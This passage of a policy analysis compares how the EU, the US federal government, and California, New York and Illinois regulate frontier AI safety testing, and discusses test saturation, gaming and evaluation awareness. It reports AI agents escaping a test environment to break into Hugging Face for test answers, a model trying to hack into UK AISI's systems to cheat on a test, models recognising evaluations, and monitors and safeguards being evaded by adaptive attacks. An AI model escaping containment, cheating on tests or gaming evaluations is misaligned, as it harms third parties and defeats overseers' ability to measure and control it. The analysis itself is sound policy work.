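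For the novice hacking test, a signatory has to examine cyber risk and make a serious effort, but it chooses the novices, the tasks and the scoring. It also sets its own pass mark, because signatories define in advance the levels of risk they will accept. Like the banking rules, the code regulates the quality of the search, but only the banking rules require official approval of the plan before the attack starts.

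Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public may get a summary. Disclosure under the Act therefore goes mainly to a regulator, with some conditions on the testing behind it.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

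The Commission's power to evaluate is perhaps as important as the fines, since the Commission can then check a developer's result instead of only reading about it. Penalising poor testing could be difficult because the Commission would have to show that a developer's methods fell short of the state of the art, and experts often disagree about what that is.

### The United States: a classified benchmark

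President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides, after consulting other officials, which models qualify.

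The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies and give officials access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model. The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before a wider release. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an earlier, unsigned draft had allowed 90 days.

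The order specifies less about testing than any of the other rules, and it doesn't use the word "red-teaming". Yet the benchmark could be very prescriptive. Federal officials choose the tasks, the scoring and the threshold without telling the public how, and a developer that takes part has to accept them.

Crossing the threshold means that the government wants to examine a model early, not that the model has failed. The order states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever officials find. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the developer is not guaranteed to see the full result.

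The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make nerve gas but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The novice hacking test is closer to the risks the order addresses, but a benchmark of advanced abilities may show little about what a beginner could do with a model.

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finished the framework on time but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials briefed companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

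Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework excluded open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This is a large gap because a developer cannot take back an open model after release, so testing it beforehand is especially valuable. A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to include open models.

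Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean less. Officials may also want to use weaknesses in real software that its makers have not yet fixed, or techniques that the NSA itself uses, and publishing those would help attackers. A secret threshold also makes it harder for a developer to keep a model's measured abilities just below it.

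These arguments do not justify hiding the whole framework. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Under the European banking rules, the stages, the minimum duration and the testers' qualifications are public, while the details of each attack stay confidential.

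Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the framework was still evolving. The second reason is weak, because NIST published two drafts of AI 800-1 while still revising it, and the comments helped with the revision.

Secrecy also makes the results hard to use. If the NSA decided that a model fell below the threshold, an outsider could not tell whether the model was weak at hacking or the test was too lax. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that classification might let the government widen or narrow the scope of its review without public notice. Even someone who obtained the results from two different years could not then reliably compare them.

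Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained unclear to much of the industry. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* described a worry that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The order's text does not support that description, but a company that wants government contracts might feel it has little choice.

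The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, had been publishing reports on the models it reviewed. The administration also told it to pause these reports while agencies implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Because of the pause, outsiders lost some public test results just as the government was starting a secret programme.

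At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was keeping to self-regulation.

### Proposals for compulsory government testing

Two American senators want to replace voluntary access with a legal duty. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over information on request, possibly including the model's code, training data and parameters. A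 developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The government would run standardised and classified tests, including attacks by red teams comparable in skill to sophisticated criminals or hostile states. The teams' methods for getting around safeguards would have to match or exceed those that officials expected real attackers to use. This would require a demanding level of effort but let the Department of Energy choose the tasks. The developer would receive a formal report on its model.

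The bill makes participation a condition of release, but it does not set a score that a model must reach. A developer that cooperated could apparently release a model with alarming results, at least until Congress passed a further law. The department would use what it learned from the tests to propose a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing.

A compulsory programme would reach developers that now refuse to cooperate, whose models may most need outside testing. It would also make the government responsible for testing every covered model well and on time. If the government had too few qualified testers, it would have to delay releases or accept shallow tests. A voluntary programme can concentrate on a few models, but a developer can withdraw when the testing becomes inconvenient.

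Britain has kept its testing voluntary. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models, often before release, under agreements with their developers.

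## What do rules that leave the method to the developer require?

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety plan, follow it and report on the results. The laws list the dangers of concern but leave developers to decide how to test for them. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027.

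### California: a plan the developer writes and must follow

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required safety testing of some models before release, and OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

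California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

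- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The novice hacking test doesn't fit this list well. A novice who asks a model for advice at every step is directing the attack, so the risk might fall outside the law even if the attack could be very destructive. If the novice types one instruction and the model does the rest, the law would probably cover the risk. A developer could therefore test only what its model can do alone. The list also omits harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice includes.

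The definition excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form without an AI model. This gives developers a reason to compare their models with a search engine, as critics of jailbreak research recommend, but the law does not require the comparison.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Four of them concern testing: the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the review of results before release, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses the tests. According to a July 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A developer that uses no outside assessors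 can apparently comply by saying so.

SB 53 also requires the developer to implement and comply with its framework. This goes further than President Biden's executive order, which probably left testing voluntary. Under SB 53, a company that promises to have 50 outside experts test each new model must hire them. The law therefore combines a management rule with an information rule. Its weakness is that a company can limit its obligations by promising less.

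A company can also change the promises in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. So it could, in principle, weaken a planned test, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later.

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the report that many developers already publish with a model.

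The law does not specify how long or detailed the summaries must be. For a hacking test, a developer could perhaps write that it had assessed cyber risk and found the risk below its threshold. It would not have to report the number of attempts, the testers' experience or whether they had a version of the model without safeguards. The legislators wrote in their findings that California needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but they did not standardise the summaries, so readers may be unable to compare two companies' results.

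Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A later analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators removed internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements late in the process. This may have been the most important change to the bill, because a company's most capable model is often unreleased.

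SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Employees who assess or manage these risks can report serious dangers and violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. Legislators dropped contractors from this protection, including the outside testers developers often hire for red-teaming.

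Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. For a company that barely counts as large, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, a small fraction of the EU AI Act's maximum.

### When a failure becomes an incident

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

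An incident qualifies if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. It also qualifies if someone dies or is injured because the developer lost control of a model or because an intruder gained access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Finally, an incident qualifies, even if no one is hurt, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

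A model deceiving its overseers is not a reportable incident if it happens in a test designed to bring out deception, such as a red-team exercise. The developer may still need to mention the result in its risk summary. The exception for tests is sensible because without it, every successful test for deception could create a legal problem, giving developers a reason to run fewer.

### What New York and Illinois add

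New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required developers to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. For the novice hacking test, this would have meant keeping records such as the tasks, prompts and scoring rules. An outsider with access to the records could then have checked a result instead of relying on a summary.

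Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole article. Pozza, Scott and White describe the final text as closer to California's law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The duty to keep repeatable records does not appear to have survived.

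Legislators in both states also dropped requirements for outside testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the first version of RAISE required third-party evaluation but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether and to what extent they used outside evaluators.

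Illinois kept the requirement in a different form when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
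|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who chooses the tests | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Outside scrutiny | The developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators | The developer discloses whether it used outside evaluators | Compulsory annual audit |
| Records that let others repeat a test | Not required | In the 2025 bill, but apparently not in the final act | No general duty, but rules on access and retention for audits |
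| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, which makes it harder for the developer to break its promises but does not strengthen weak ones. For example, if the framework promises a two-hour hacking test with three office workers, the developer passes once the auditor confirms that the test took place.

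New York's law may become more demanding without another vote, because it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could perhaps require better records of tests.

The 72-hour deadline is better than 15 days, especially if other companies' models might have the same flaw. Illinois also requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). But shorter deadlines help only with events that meet the definition of an incident, and California's first year showed that this definition can leave out a lot.

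### Why legislators left the method open

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked experts to study how the state should regulate advanced AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify", and SB 53 followed three months later.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious dangers. SB 53 is meant to reduce this problem by producing evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies'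 claims.

Developers' expertise is a strong reason to let them design the tests. A developer knows how its model works, which tools it can use and where earlier versions failed, and it can rewrite a test in a week. Expertise is a weaker reason to let developers set the thresholds. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept. SB 53 leaves both the tests and the thresholds to the company.

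The worry about entrenchment is also reasonable, but it is mainly an argument against putting tests in a statute. New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, and the act takes effect about 18 months later. A list of hacking tasks in the first version could have been out of date before any company had to use it. A regulator with rulemaking power, such as New York's new office, could update a list more often, and legislators could require good records without choosing any tasks.

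The argument from evidence depends on what companies disclose and who sees it. If a company disclosed only a one-paragraph summary, legislators would learn very little about how to write a better rule. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

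The "verify" part of "trust but verify" is less developed. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that California had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a fair reading of the statute, which creates no inspectors and gives the state no right to run its own tests. The Attorney General can use general powers to investigate a company, but usually does so after something has gone wrong.

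Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and write that it should not be the last word on governing advanced AI. Two of the writers now have a direct stake in how the law develops, since one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a similar law, but three recent proposals would divide the work of testing in different ways.

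The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set up a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. The draft appears to leave testing methods to developers, as the state laws do. It could also stop states from prescribing their own methods while the override lasted. SB 53 might lose much of its effect, since it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

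The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would give licensed private assessors a larger role. Developers would lose some control over testing, but Congress would not have to write the tests. The European rules for banks also regulate the testers more than the attacks. The effect would depend largely on the conditions for a licence, and on whether a developer could pick the most lenient assessor and pay its fees.

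The third proposal comes from Anthropic, a developer. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would not need a licence under it. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

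Anthropic's version would probably leave more freedom over method than the FRONTIER Act, because a government that licenses assessors can refuse or withdraw a licence when their work is poor. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### The first year of SB 53

California has not published figures on how well SB 53 is working. There is no official count of developers' frameworks because developers post them on their own websites and the law does not create a central register. The California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for confidential reports but does not give the number received.

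The office must produce its first summary of incidents in 2027. It will combine and anonymise the reports, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out for the news site CalMatters. The summary may reveal a trend, but it could not help a customer choose a safer product or an outside researcher repeat a test.

The first public dispute came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. The framework required extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception and sabotage of safety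 research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

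OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests that determined whether it applied, interpreted the results and explained what the rule meant. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation, but it would first have to work out what an imprecise company document required. Companies may learn from this to write vaguer frameworks, because a specific promise is easier to break.

Yet the episode also shows why the law can be useful. Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety framework faced bad publicity at most. Once the law took effect, an outside group could compare a company's public promise with its system card and point to a possible breach of the law. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and it does not appear to have brought a case over the model.

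A much bigger test came in July, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of unreleased models. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face found that the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

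According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the law counts that as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators created this gap when they narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. It was therefore up to the companies to tell the public about the most important AI safety failure of the law's first year, and they chose to. Officials may have learned something from OpenAI's confidential summaries of internal risks, but outsiders cannot check.

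California did not require a report of the attack, so a faster deadline would not have helped. Even a report 72 hours after discovery would probably have come too late to stop the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. New York's final act shares some key definitions with California's, so it might not cover a similar break-in either.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August it asked for stricter rules. It wanted the bill to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported the objection that costly new duties could protect OpenAI from competitors with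 fewer resources. That may be one of OpenAI's motives, but the gap it identified in SB 53 is real.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. He brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, which are older and much more general than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that he is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

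According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson said that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

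The lawsuit suggests that an investigator with a subpoena can learn much more than a reader of voluntary disclosures. It is California's biggest legal action over AI testing so far, and it relies on general consumer and nuisance law. Bonta does not appear to have sought any penalties under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months.

Supporters can still make a good case for the law. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A fixed set of hacking tasks written in 2025 might not have covered hundreds of agents escaping from the test itself. SB 53 also made companies legally responsible for keeping their promises, at fairly low cost to them. Two more states have copied its main features. One year is a short time to judge a law whose first official report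 isn't due until 2027.

The most damaging criticism is that the law requires so little that compliance proves almost nothing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described OpenAI's alleged violation as "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it or change it openly, and tell the truth. Even Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. The July break-in supports the critics on incident reporting, because it fell outside the state's reporting system. It is weaker evidence that California should have prescribed the tests, because OpenAI was already testing for hacking ability when its models escaped. The state lacked a rule requiring developers to contain the test safely and report the failure.

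California legislators are now trying to strengthen SB 53. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which her office calls the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). In *RTFB*, AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the bill and endorsed it, subject to technical corrections, as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. But if Congress passed the Great American AI Act as drafted, it could override some of the new requirements before they had produced any results.

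## What goes wrong when the method is prescribed?

California's legislators left testing methods to developers partly because they expected detailed rules to go out of date. Critics of prescription also argue that there may be no settled method to write into law, that companies and models can game a known test, and that a required minimum may become the most that anyone does.

These arguments are strongest against a rule that sets tasks and a pass mark, like the Chinese question banks, and weaker against one that sets the length of a test and the skill of the testers, like the European banking rules.

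### There may be no settled method

To put the novice hacking test into law, a legislator would have to choose the novices, the tasks and a score that separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Experts could reasonably disagree about all three. If the legislator chooses badly, every developer has to run the wrong test, and a company that invents a better one still has to pay to run the required one.

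OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, would require companies to evaluate their models for severe risks. The most capable models would also need an evaluation by CAISI before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and concluded that the most important duties rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

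The largest gaps concern loss of control and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Khan found no accepted way to measure either, and no agreed methods even for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although several provisions depend on it. Such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan noted that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

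OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the missing methods later, with developers. Khan warned that Congress might override the state laws before the federal tests were ready, leaving the country with neither. Khan also worried that companies would shape the benchmarks that officials use to judge them. That has a precedent in China, where several AI developers helped draft the national standard.

Recent evaluations suggest that Khan is right about the state of the methods. Experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether some leading alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, are meaningful. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one task, a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers.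 This approach may have been a sensible use of limited time, but it would be hard to write into a statute.

Thresholds, like tests, are unsettled. Reviewing Anthropic's system card for the same model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) called decisions about risk categories "a function of vibes". In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what number would have crossed it.

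*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains when specific rules work better than general principles, comparing a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know exactly what the speed limit requires, and the police can enforce it with a camera, but whoever sets the limit has to know that 70 is about right. Specific rules also tend to cover too much or too little, and they need frequent updates when the technology is new. Principles leave interpretation to companies, which usually have more expertise, but they cost more to enforce and can make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

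Specific rules are therefore better when the regulator already knows what good practice looks like and doesn't expect it to change soon. Schuett and colleagues thought that frontier AI mostly didn't meet these conditions in 2024. They recommended starting mainly with principles and adding more specific requirements over time, although they accepted that some requirements could be rules from the start.

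Their advice supports pure disclosure less than it may seem to. One of their seven assumptions was that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they wanted regulators and third parties to monitor developers' compliance closely. They also assumed that regulators had limited expertise and urged governments to build it up quickly. Some governments have made progress. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems.

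The lack of a settled method is a good reason not to write tasks and thresholds into law yet, but a much weaker reason to leave the conditions of a test unregulated. Officials can require that testers have enough time, and that they have access to a version of the model without safeguards, without knowing how to measure loss of control. They can also wait for testing practices to develop and then make them compulsory, as the European Union did with its tests for banks.

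Immature methods are a problem for disclosure rules too, because if nobody knows how to measure a danger, a developer's own result may not mean much. Khan thinks transparency is the part of OpenAI's proposal that Congress could set up fastest, since templates already exist, but this only means that companies could start filing reports soon.

### Fixed tests age

A benchmark is most useful when some models do well on it and others do badly. Once every new model gets nearly everything right, the benchmark is "saturated" and its score no longer shows how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test.

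Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that METR suggested for the federal questionnaire, quickly became outdated. At its release in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5 percent of the challenges without guidance. Anthropic reported that its best model in February 2025 solved about 36 percent when given ten tries at each challenge, and that a newer model solved about 76 percent in September. By early 2026, the company reported a score close to 100 percent with 30 tries. These figures are hard to compare exactly because the number of tries differed, but a reporting form based on Cybench would have lost most of its value in about a year and a half.

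METR has had the same difficulty with its own tasks. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so. It still judged, partly from information Anthropic provided, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. When existing tests cannot establish a model's limits, evaluators have to rely more on judgement and on what the developer tells them.

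A saturated test of a dangerous ability is still somewhat useful. If a model solves every challenge in a hacking test, officials know it can do at least that much, and this may be enough to justify stronger safeguards. But they can't use the test to tell a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one.

Tests of safeguards become outdated because attackers adapt. If a rule lists the attacks that a model must withstand, a developer can train the model to withstand them, but real attackers will try others. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally let through almost no attacks. Testers who adapted their methods to each defence got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that UK AISI found a similar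 weakness in an AI monitor that watches another model for sabotage. The monitor missed at most 0.5 percent of harmful actions in standard attacks but up to 23 percent in optimised ones.

One way to avoid this is to measure how long skilled testers need to succeed instead of counting how many known attacks fail. UK AISI's testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested, which a fixed list of attacks might not have done. But the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly 40-fold, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden that improvement.

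Updating a test is harder when the government writes it than when companies do, though defenders of prescription usually answer that governments can do it. Chinese companies write their own questions, so they can update them every month. Khan points out that American agencies must generally give notice, take comments and justify each change to a binding rule. This process can easily take longer than a benchmark stays useful.

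A law could instead require developers to use the current version of a test that a technical body maintains. This would be faster, but Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most expertise. Frequent changes also make results from different years hard to compare. The body could reduce this problem by keeping some old tasks in each new version, at least until models had solved them all.

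### A known test can be gamed

Car makers have had decades to learn how to do well in a prescribed test. Until 2017, European laboratories measured a new car's fuel consumption on rollers, using the same driving pattern for every car. Manufacturers knew the pattern and could prepare for it. They could fully charge the battery beforehand, for example, or choose tyres that rolled unusually easily, and much of this was legal.

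In its *From Laboratory to Road* reports, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation, compared official test results with records from drivers and leasing companies. Cars on the road emitted more carbon dioxide than the test indicated, and the gap grew for years. It shrank when Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test, then began to grow again.

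| Year of the cars | Laboratory test | Average emissions on the road, compared with the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | About 9% higher |
| 2016 | Old | About 42% higher |
| 2018 | New | About 8% higher |
| 2022 | New | About 14% higher |

The last two figures come from Germany, so they are not perfectly comparable with the first two. Still, the gap grew a lot under the old test. A car with an official consumption of 5 litres per 100 kilometres would have used about 5.5 litres on the road in 2001 and 7.1 litres in 2016. Buyers and governments thought cars were becoming more efficient much faster than they were. Europe's experience suggests that updating a test can help a great deal, but that manufacturers soon start adapting to the new one.

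Volkswagen went further and broke the law. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped uncover the problem by using portable instruments to measure emissions from cars on ordinary roads, which the official test did not require.

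European regulators then added a compulsory road test. They set limits on its length, the temperature and the mix of city, country and motorway driving, but the traffic and exact speeds vary from trip to trip. A manufacturer can't prepare for every possible trip, so the easiest way to pass is to build a cleaner car. Diesel cars approved under later versions of the test emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier diesels. The road test is probably the best precedent for prescribing the conditions of a test instead of its tasks.

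AI developers could game a known test in similar ways. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 20 percent of dangerous questions, and a prescribed test contains 1,000 such questions, 900 of them public. The developer could train the model to refuse those 900. If the model still answered 20 percent of the other 100, it would fail only 2 percent of the test, although its behaviour on new questions had not improved.

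Secret questions, drawn at random from a large bank, are a good defence against this. Officials could also score public and secret questions separately. In the example, the model would fail none of the public questions and 20 percent of the secret ones. That difference would be evidence that the developer had trained for the test. The classified American benchmark at least keeps its questions secret.

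Secrecy does less to stop a model that cheats during the test. UK AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, so no model could solve it. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Prescribing the tasks would not have helped, but a rule could require testers to look for cheating before they report a score. OpenAI recommends that evaluators explain how they checked for such shortcuts, and for refusals that hide what a model can do.

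### Models that notice the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a test, but an AI model may learn to recognise one without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

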